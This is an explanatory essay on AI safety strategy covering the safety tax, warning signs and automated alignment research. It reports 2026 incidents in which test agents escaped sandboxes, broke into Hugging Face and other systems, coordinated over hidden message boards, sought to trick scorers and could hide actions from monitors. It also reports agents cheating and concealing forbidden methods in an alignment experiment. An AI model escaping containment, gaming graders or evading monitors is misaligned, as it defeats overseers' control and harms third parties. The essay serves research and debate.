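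Irving gives an example from Google DeepMind in about 2022. His team's model, Sparrow, was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions. After they trained it to write poetry too, it still answered questions politely but readily wrote horrible racist poems. The team could fix this by changing the data, as engineers usually can with a weak system. Irving accepts that better models may also generalise better, but he doesn't think people should rely on this as heavily as the companies do.

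### The safety tax

Even a safeguard that works can arrive too late if developers find it too burdensome. The safety tax is the extra money, extra time or lost performance involved in building a system safely rather than as fast as possible. If the fast route takes ten months and the safe one twelve, the tax is 20%.

AI companies already accept some of the burden that safeguards impose. OpenAI monitors every external use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power. It trains frontier models without live internet access, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its own standards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the new requirements slow the company's releases. So the burden is not yet so great that companies refuse to accept it, though they might be doing less than they should.

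The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that the "tax", or extra effort, needed to avoid an existential catastrophe is probably highest at intermediate levels of AI capability. Systems about as clever as people have few ways to threaten humanity. They would struggle to build an independent power base or run a secret research laboratory on stolen chips, and preventing them from doing so should take fairly little effort.

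Later, once people understand very capable systems well, safety may again require few extra resources. Researchers will have found ways to build minds that mostly think in safe ways by design, so these minds will need less supervision. Much of the theory for aligning superintelligence will exist by then, and everyone will know better which methods are dangerous, making it easier to agree to avoid them.

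On this account, the worst period is mild to moderate superintelligence, when systems are strong enough to cause a catastrophe but the theory isn't ready. During this period, AI might also speed up capability research much more than safety research, because capability is easier to score automatically. Cotton-Barratt admits that AI could instead speed up safety research more, and he isn't very confident in the account as a whole.

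If he is right, the peak tax matters much more than the average. Suppose the tax is 10% today, 300% at the peak and 20% afterwards, and that competing companies will accept at most 50%. Their record will look good for years, until the tax reaches six times what they will accept. Irving mentions safer algorithms that would be two to ten times slower, which is a tax of 100% to 900%. He thinks developers might use them if everyone slowed down for a while.

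The weak point in Cotton-Barratt's argument is the fall in the safety tax after its peak, which depends on methods carrying over to stronger systems. A new way of building AI could make the old methods obsolete and push the tax up again. The early part of the curve may also be too optimistic, if Cappelen and colleagues are right that many human-level systems could threaten humanity together. But the rise towards the middle fits the recent evidence fairly well. Monitoring took little effort while models wrote their plans in plain English, and it will take more if they stop.

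### Whether safety research speeds up capability

Some critics think that safety research defeats its own purpose. Training models on human ratings, for example, made them useful enough to sell, and the money from customers and investors paid for more capable models. Pachocki says that progress in safety and progress in capability are closely connected at OpenAI. He cites training on human ratings, and also chain-of-thought monitoring, which became possible only because of advances in reasoning.

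In the numerical example, the margin shrinks by one level a year. A research project that raises safeguards by one level and capability by half a level adds half a level to the margin, so the margin lasts six months longer. A project that raises capability by one level and safeguards by half a level makes it run out six months sooner. Critics therefore have to show that safety research sped up capability by more than it improved safeguards, not just that it sped up capability.

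Christiano argued in 2023 that without his team's work on human ratings, others would soon have developed something similar, because companies needed their models to be useful. Withholding the method would mostly have delayed progress, which would then have come faster. This is plausible, but it means the work deserves less credit for improving safety as well as less blame for speeding up AI. If companies would have made their models more obedient anyway, safety researchers added little by doing it for them. They would do better to work on things that customers don't pay for, such as finding out whether a model has a hidden goal.

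Another version of the complaint is that safety work short of a perfect solution only encourages reckless development. Tamlyn Hunt argues this in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, written before GPT-5, because he thinks a superintelligence would exploit any gap in its safeguards, however small. Jan Leike, then still at OpenAI, told him that nothing in the real world is perfect, and that solutions are either good enough or not. Roman Yampolskiy agrees with Hunt that perfect solutions are impossible, but still thought research might raise the chance of success from 1% to 2%.

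Yampolskiy's answer works only if the research doesn't also make people more willing to take the risk. Suppose a society has a 10% chance of building superintelligence when success looks hopeless, and a 50% chance when safety work makes success look feasible. If that work cuts the chance that superintelligence causes disaster from 99% to 90%, the overall risk still rises from about 10% to 45%. Hunt's worry is reasonable where confidence grows faster than safety. The remedy is to measure safety accurately, which is itself a kind of safety research.

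Monitoring is the hardest case. Pachocki expects progress in AI to depend increasingly on how confident developers are in their monitoring. If so, better monitoring would directly let them build more capable systems sooner. That is a problem only for people who want capability to stop advancing altogether. If a developer waits until it is confident in its monitoring before building a more capable system, its safeguards are keeping pace, and faster progress on monitoring shortens the wait. The danger comes from developers who go ahead without that confidence.

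## Whether warning signs lead to action

A developer that goes ahead before its safeguards are ready may still get a warning in time. One of its systems might misbehave in an alarming but limited way, giving people a chance to stop and fix the problem. The warning can prevent a catastrophe only if somebody notices it, the people in charge believe it, investigators find the cause, everyone it concerns acts, and the fix works and keeps working.

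If each of these five conditions had an independent 80% chance of being met, a warning would lead to a lasting repair about a third of the time. Three separate warnings would raise the chance of at least one lasting repair to about 70%. Several small accidents are therefore more useful than one, provided they all come early enough.

Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (2017) gives a reason to doubt that people will react to warning signs at all. It describes a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks fear of looking foolish held the students back more than doubt that there was a fire. In a passage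 quoted in Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?*, he points out that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, but that people leave when it rings because they know nobody will laugh at them.

He argues that AI has no such alarm. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes a fire alarm from a warning shot, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could have been a fire alarm if people had widely agreed beforehand that it meant general human-level reasoning was close. But people had not widely agreed on the meaning of this or earlier milestones, such as winning at chess, and AI systems have now passed them all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *October 2017 Newsletter* quotes the essay's conclusion that people who wait for an alarm will at best act too late to help much.

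Others hope that a limited accident would bring the agreement that benchmarks did not. Seeing why a test score matters takes some expertise, but anyone can understand a break-in, and when there is a victim, regulators have something to investigate. The events of 2026 were a good test of this hope.

### Noticing the signs

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The test environment was supposed to have no internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research later examined the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged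 more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August shows that its staff noticed signs of trouble more than six weeks before the break-in. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the board during a test. On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of the service.

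Other incidents took much longer to notice. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines got into an Australian Medicare portal without authorisation and opened some private files. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found out on 11 August, 54 days later, while reviewing its models' past activity. The Australian authorities said the agent had not reached any individual's personal data. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These notifications show that OpenAI was looking hard for old incidents but had missed many of them when they happened.

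### Believing them

On 27 June, the on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline and blocked the route the agents had used, and the next day it told the software's maker about the flaw. But it restarted the tests on 7 July, and the leaders responsible for incident response still did not appreciate how significant it was that agents were communicating with one another.

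OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. A simple explanation for the delay is that most alerts are harmless. If one alert in a hundred is serious, staff who let every test continue will be right 99% of the time, and their judgement will look good until a serious alert comes. Yudkowsky's smoke experiment explains the delay only loosely, since there is no evidence that anybody kept quiet for fear of looking foolish.

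OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a later change that addresses this problem. The most serious alerts now go immediately to the safety, security and research teams. Staff no longer need proof of danger before they stop a test, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

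### Tracing the cause

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. It knew an autonomous AI agent was responsible but not whose it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity on its internal systems. Its investigators then found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

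The answer came quickly, four days after Hugging Face's announcement, but OpenAI was partly lucky. A separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert, not the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to suspect them. Hugging Face would probably have found the connection eventually, because its investigation had turned up the address of an OpenAI server.

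It was harder to establish why the agents did it. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be highly persistent, and training sometimes rewarded it for getting around obstacles in ways nobody intended. In one training task, an agent broke into the place that held the program it had to recreate, copied it, and received full credit.

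OpenAI had trained some of the July agents while the earlier message board was still open. After it closed that board, those agents set up a new one. The delay in acting on the signs from May may therefore have made the problem worse by giving later agents a chance to learn the behaviour.

The two investigations differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes them as trying to find the answers online. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The agents already had a way to produce the answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. The agents' motive affects how to fix the problem, because better protection for the answers would not stop an agent that is trying to trick the scorer.

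The outside investigators spent only six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, although they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were outside their remit, so they could not check why staff had let the tests continue. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a forum version of the report, wants a neutral body with the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR similarly wants companies to log such incidents systematically, and independent researchers to investigate the worst ones or at least review the investigations.

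### Who acted, and how soon

Other developers can act on a warning only if they hear about it. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic's tests dated back to April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026).

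| Incident | When it happened | When outsiders heard | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 21 July, publicly | 8 days from the end of the attack |
| OpenAI's agent enters a Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September, Australian government | 84 days |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | During tests dating back to April | 30 July, publicly | Up to three or four months |
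| OpenAI's agent reaches an outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September, publicly | At most 5 days |

ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) also names Google among the companies affected. Neither ETV Bharat nor Axios gives dates for the events at Google or Meta, so the disclosures don't show how long either company took to find or admit a problem.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 54 days to notice the intrusion and another 30 days to tell the Australian government. It told the public about the Hugging Face attack within a day of making the connection, but the victim had already announced the attack. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company kept quiet for weeks about its agents using the wiki as a message board. The September case is more encouraging, because OpenAI disclosed it within days even though no victim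 had come forward.

Noticing and publishing breaches quickly matters because companies run similar tests. If Anthropic had noticed and published its first breach in April, OpenAI's staff would have had good reason to take the signs in May more seriously.

OpenAI also delayed its own work. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the attack. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

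OpenAI paused in August partly because of the attack and partly because it had found preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its own safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. The pause therefore shows that OpenAI was willing to slow down, but not that an accident alone would have been enough to make it do so.

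Governments did less to change how companies develop AI. In late August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents. These requests could help establish what went wrong, but they do not make other developers change their tests. In September, President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers. Trump then said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

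That month OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly while searching federal websites over the summer. The outside evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into an Education Department site. OpenAI has not confirmed this. The department found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases, and the financial regulator said the agents had not accessed any non-public information on its site.

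The hope that an accident would bring agreement has partly come true. By late September, the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slowdown. But Trump still thought fears about AI were overblown, so the attack was not a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense.

### Whether the repairs held

OpenAI's first repair, a rebuilt version of the compromised service, went online early on 6 July, but the company's agents had reached the internet again by the start of 8 July. Closing the original route did not undo what agents had already learned or remove what they had left in the system. On 19 July a different model found security keys left by earlier agents and used them to make itself an administrator.

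The August repairs were much more thorough, but another agent got out on 20 September. It was in training and had to identify who wrote a blog post using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to a public chatbot. It first asked for the capital of France to check that the connection worked, then sent 18 more questions, most containing clues from its task.

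Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours after that person acknowledged the alert, five times the 30 minutes in the August rules. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the run should have stopped automatically, and when it did not, staff were confused about whether to stop it themselves.

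The safety case, a structured argument that the training run was safe enough, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any successful attempt. The first assumption was wrong. Monitoring did catch the attempt this time, but OpenAI's review found that it had underrated the seriousness of earlier escapes by the same route. The company had sometimes taken an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for as a sign that the agent had not escaped.

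OpenAI stopped the affected run and decided not to resume training that model. It later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October and announced this three weeks later in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* appears to count from the escape, so the wider pause was probably shorter than 11 days. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of its own agents look for ways out. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the company had kept a few connections after July for purposes such as logging and authentication, and the agents gained limited internet access through weaknesses in almost all of them. OpenAI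 fixed what they found and now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

It was much better for OpenAI to find these holes deliberately than by accident, but the holes also show how incomplete the July repair was. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws from that review that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this when they reported their findings on 22 October.

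OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the clearest case of a company acting on a warning before release, although OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

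### Learning or treating symptoms

An optimist can point out that OpenAI responded far better in September than in July. In July, the company started containing the agents 12 days after they reached the internet. In September it took less than three hours, and the agent had done nothing worse than question a chatbot. OpenAI has also tested its new monitoring on the July records, accepted delays, and published many of its own mistakes.

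Optimists have to explain why the break-in happened despite three earlier sets of warning signs, and why staff missed the 30-minute limit a month after OpenAI announced it. They may be able to, since new procedures often go wrong at first, but most of the evidence that the response has improved comes from OpenAI itself.

A pessimist would say that OpenAI keeps closing routes while its agents keep finding new ones. The September escape supports this view, because OpenAI says its training already correctly penalised what the agent did. The penalty had evidently not yet removed the behaviour, though it might have done so later in the run. OpenAI also wrote in November that it relies heavily on containment during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, which partly supports the pessimist's view.

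Pessimists have to explain why fairly simple measures made such a difference. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, giving models the instructions and software that customers use made them more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. The company has also changed its training to discourage such behaviour. Both measures target the models' behaviour rather than just patching a network, but an agent that follows instructions in today's tests may not do so when it is more capable.

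The optimist seems right that OpenAI has become better at noticing and containing failures, and the pessimist seems right that it has not yet shown it can remove their cause. Containment may be enough while people can still repair the damage from failures that get through, but it has to work against each new model, and newer models are better at finding flaws. The number of attempts to escape would be a better measure of progress than the number of escapes, because better containment can reduce escapes even if models try just as often. If each new model tried less often under the same conditions, training would probably be addressing the cause.

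## Whether AI can do the safety research

Removing the cause of AI misbehaviour, instead of just containing the misbehaviour, takes research that few people are available to do. Many optimists expect AI to make up for this shortage. They propose building moderately capable systems that people can trust, then using those systems to work out how to align stronger ones. This is called automated alignment research, which is safety research done mostly by AI systems.

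### From Superalignment to a chain of models

The best-known version of the plan came from the OpenAI team that Jan Leike led with Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) admitted that the company had no way to control a potentially superintelligent AI. Its training methods relied on people judging a model's work, and people can't reliably judge the work of something much smarter than they are. The team therefore planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. To check this researcher, they would search automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal activity. They would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their methods detected the problem.

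OpenAI gave its Superalignment team four years and dissolved it after about ten months. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the computing power it had been promised. Its end is therefore better evidence of the company's priorities than of whether its plan could work. The promise covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share would have shrunk as the company's total grew. If the total had grown fivefold, the share would have been 4%.

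The idea continued after the team ended. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that once its model Claude is better at alignment research than the best people, the company might want it to align its stronger successors directly. Geoffrey Irving told Reed that he and Dario Amodei had disagreed about the assumption behind the idea at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as it grew, and Irving was much less confident.

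Irving and three colleagues at the AI Security Institute later set the plan out as a chain. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), it runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers establish that a first system, Agent 0, is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective.
2. Agent 0 and human researchers look for ways to align Agent 1, and estimate the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming.
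3. If the risk looks low enough, Agent 1 joins the workforce and helps do the same for Agent 2.
4. The process repeats, with people doing less of the research each time.

The approach is attractive because no single step has to be large. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joseph Carlsmith adds that building a trustworthy AI that does research as well as the best humans can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. It might also be the only one of the two that people can build without AI's help. He points out that nobody expects people to build a superintelligence without AI doing much of the capability research.

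The chain can break in several ways. An agent might sabotage the work. The agents and their human colleagues might find no way to align the next model, but they would at least know it and could stop. Bowkis and colleagues worry most that everyone will sincerely believe they have aligned the model when they haven't.

### An experiment with ten alignment failures

The best evidence for the plan so far comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which Anthropic published in August. The experiment tested whether AI agents could fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. An earlier project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), had found that agents could outperform people on one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

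| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that comes wrapped in a trick |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows to be false |
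| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each would propose a training method, write it up as a short paper before seeing any results, and train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result where the other four could read and build on it. The agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from Claude or any other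 stronger model, or to train on test questions. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read their code to enforce these rules.

Chen and colleagues judged success on three to five benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark they calculated

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

and then took the geometric mean, which punishes uneven results. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third would score 32%, although the ordinary average is 55%. They disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

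The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly held up in Petri, a tool that tests models in simulated conversations designed to draw out bad behaviour. These extra tests make it unlikely that the agents had only learned to game the scoring. When agents optimised against a single benchmark, the results did not generalise.

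For comparison, 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years proposed methods for seven of the failures. Each had written a paper on the relevant subject and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the cost of the chips, and the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

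The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents tested about 150 methods for each failure and only the best one counted. Even if all 150 were equally good and the scores varied only by luck, the best score would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the model and passed the capability check, so the agents had little to beat. Anthropic's announcement shows agents closing 85% of the gap on deception and people closing 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

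The experiment shows that cheap, fast trial and error beats untested expert ideas. It is much weaker evidence that the agents have good research judgement. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their scores, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the agents may not need human guidance. But the agents relied heavily on research people had already published. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one known technique, and in a single trial without the survey of published research, they closed 21% of the gap, down from 29%.

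In a further test, closer to the chain, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet raised the model's score on a Petri audit of the ten failures to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. This is impressive, though Sonnet was optimising for the same audit that graded its work, and Anthropic's ordinary training has to deal with far more than ten failures. The two models are also only 2 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate.

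Chen and colleagues list other limits. They did not test whether the improvements survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks. The accepted methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured, and researchers at the leading companies might have produced better ideas than the 28 did. The most important limit is that the results cover only failures that people already know how to measure.

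### How much faster safety research could go

The work that still needs people limits how much AI can speed up both safety and capability research. As an invented example, suppose people have to do 30% of safety research at their usual pace, because its results are hard to interpret, but only 10% of capability research, where a benchmark usually shows whether an idea worked. If AI makes the rest ten times faster, the formula given earlier shows that safety research becomes 1 / (0.3 + 0.7/10), or about 2.7, times as fast overall, and capability research about 5.3 times. The table adds another invented case, in which capability researchers also spend 30% of their time waiting for large training runs that can't be sped up.

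| | Share that can't speed up | Speed-up if AI does the rest 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI does the rest instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Capability research | 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| Capability research that also waits for training runs | 40% | 2.2 | 2.5 |

In the first two rows, AI greatly speeds up safety research but still makes the situation worse. Without AI, a safeguard that takes four years to develop arrives a year before a dangerous capability that takes five. With AI, the safeguard takes about 18 months and the capability about 11, so the safeguard arrives roughly half a year too late. Even faster AI doesn't help, because the ratio of the capability speedup to the safety speedup rises from about 2 to about 3.

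The third row reverses the comparison. Carlsmith thinks safety experiments often need much less computing power than capability experiments, so a shortage of chips could slow capability research more than safety research. That would change if models started scheming as a result of pretraining, since researchers would have to repeat pretraining in many ways to learn how to prevent it. Irving thinks theoretical work on alignment may be unusually easy to automate, because models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and check proofs without large training runs. He has co-founded a nonprofit, Resolution, partly to try this.

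The comparison could also reverse if AI took over some of the judgement. Cutting the human share of safety research from 30% to 10% would put it level with capability research in the second row. Whether handing over that judgement is wise depends on whether people can tell good AI judgement from bad.

### Whether people could check the results

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where experts can reasonably disagree about whether the work is good. Alignment has many fuzzy tasks because researchers have to judge how far results from weaker models and artificial tests apply to a powerful model with a real opportunity to do harm.

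People make such mistakes too, but there are reasons to think AI's would be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. An AI team could therefore make fewer errors than a human team and still leave more uncaught. Suppose the human team makes ten errors and reviewers catch eight, while the AI team makes five and reviewers catch one. Two errors remain in the human team's work and four in the AI team's. AI also makes mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it under the file name "scheming_test.py", which the model taking the test can read.

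Combining results is just as hard as producing them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the next model is scheming, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the risk falls to about 0.02%. But if all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and makes the papers worthless, the risk is about 2%, some eighty times higher. Each paper could be sound given its assumptions, and the combined conclusion would still be badly overconfident. Copies of one model seem especially likely to produce evidence that shares a flaw in this way, because they have the same training and the same blind spots.

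A lot of alignment work is ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of judging, so Carlsmith would automate that part first. He would then use the extra labour to find better ways of checking the rest, which he calls conceptual research and which people have to evaluate mainly by thinking and arguing about it. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields could then try to reproduce those results with the model's help, using different methods of checking its work. Since the right answers are known, the experiment would show which methods work.

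One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides who is right. Irving, who helped develop it, gives the example of Lyndon Johnson, who as Senate majority leader watched senators come and go from the chamber and called votes when the balance suited him. An equally sharp opponent could have told everyone what he was doing, and they could have changed the rule. Debate works best when an argument is a series of steps and one bad step is enough to refute it. According to Bowkis and colleagues, neither debate nor competing methods can yet combine many uncertain, overlapping pieces of evidence, as judging a whole model requires.

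The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bowkis and colleagues also want experiments on tasks that experts can judge and other people can't, and Carlsmith agrees that checking is most likely to fail in conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy AI researcher without major conceptual advances, but he expects the full path to a safe superintelligence to need them. His order of work seems right, but it still leaves a gap, because specialists eventually agree on answers in string theory and may not agree on whether a new kind of mind is safe.

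### Whether the helper can be trusted

A scheming agent could hide flaws in its research or deliberately underperform. In the August experiment, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model in case it scored better by chance, but eight had tried to conceal a forbidden method from the reviewer. None of the methods reported as successes came from cheating. But Chen and colleagues caught the cheating partly by reading the agents' written reasoning, which reveals less in newer models.

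Carlsmith disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares's view that any system clever enough to help would be too dangerous. He argues that an AI able to take control of the world could also do alignment research as well as the best people, partly because it would eventually have to align its own successors. Somebody will therefore probably have capable enough systems for a while before anyone loses control. The argument is persuasive about ability, but it doesn't show how long that period would last or that the systems would be willing to help. Carlsmith hopes that scheming won't arise in the systems people want to use, or that researchers will detect and prevent it. He calls a third option, getting good research out of a scheming system, "quite scary".

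A more cautious group would hand over work only as systems show they can do it. In Bowkis and colleagues' version, agents start by writing code and running experiments, while people set the direction and judge the evidence. Agents get the main responsibility only after they outperform people at every relevant task. Carlsmith likewise distinguishes having an excellent AI researcher from handing responsibility over to it, since people could let automated research run and step in only when they see a problem.

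This kind of caution makes a disastrous mistake less likely, but it also keeps safety research dependent on human judgement, which is what slows it in the calculation above. A developer in a race could speed up the research by trusting its agents sooner than the evidence justifies, and might not find out that it had trusted them too soon.

### Which problems get the labour

AI labour will probably go first to problems that have benchmarks. If ten kinds of failure have benchmarks and an eleventh doesn't, agents could raise the average score from 50% to 95% without working on the eleventh, which might be the one that matters. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that handing research to nearly human-level systems might seem fine at first, and that people could easily become complacent.

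Chen and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest training a model on the history of earlier systems to predict which new failures will appear in the next one. They also expect progress to slow as failures become harder to observe. Each of their agents made about thirty attempts in two days. If a failure showed up only after an agent had worked for three days, thirty attempts in a row would take three months.

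Companies also have to decide how much of their AI labour to devote to safety. Suppose a company can run 100,000 AI researchers and assigns 5% of them to safety. It could truthfully advertise that it has 5,000 safety researchers, about eight times the number of people who worked full-time on technical safety in 2025, while the other 95,000 made models more capable. Carlsmith calls failing to devote enough labour to safety an extremely serious problem and says he has no clever solution. Companies simply have to commit the computing power, staff and time, but OpenAI's Superalignment team is a poor precedent.

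### Problems that can't wait for an aligned superintelligence

Some people argue that alignment is the only problem worth working on now, since an aligned superintelligence could solve all the others. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept this for some problems. They see little point in searching by hand for new drugs, for example, if AI will soon do it far better. But they identify two kinds of problem that people can't put off.

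The first arises before any superintelligence is available to help. For example, a small group of people could use moderately capable AI to seize a country. This would not count as a catastrophe as defined here, because people would still be in control. But others could not rely on a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the group would own it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a coup would probably be possible sooner than a takeover by AI alone, since the AI would have willing human help.

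In the second kind, the chance to deal with the problem comes well before the problem does. New institutions and treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligent advice may not speed that up much, because people still have to read, argue and vote. If history had run ten times faster, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Leaders serve terms of several years, so whoever holds office when AI starts to advance rapidly will probably make the decisions.

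Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows which country will reach superintelligence first, because the winner would have no reason to offer them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise now to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it gets there first. Either country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it.

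## Whether development can be slowed enough

If AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, researchers will have enough time to develop safeguards only if capability grows more slowly. In the earlier example, where capability rose by three levels a year and safeguards by two, capability growth would have to fall by a third just to stop the margin from shrinking. By the end of 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted some form of slowdown but disagreed about who should enforce it.

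### Six policies that people call slowing down

| Policy | What it restricts | Who would check | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
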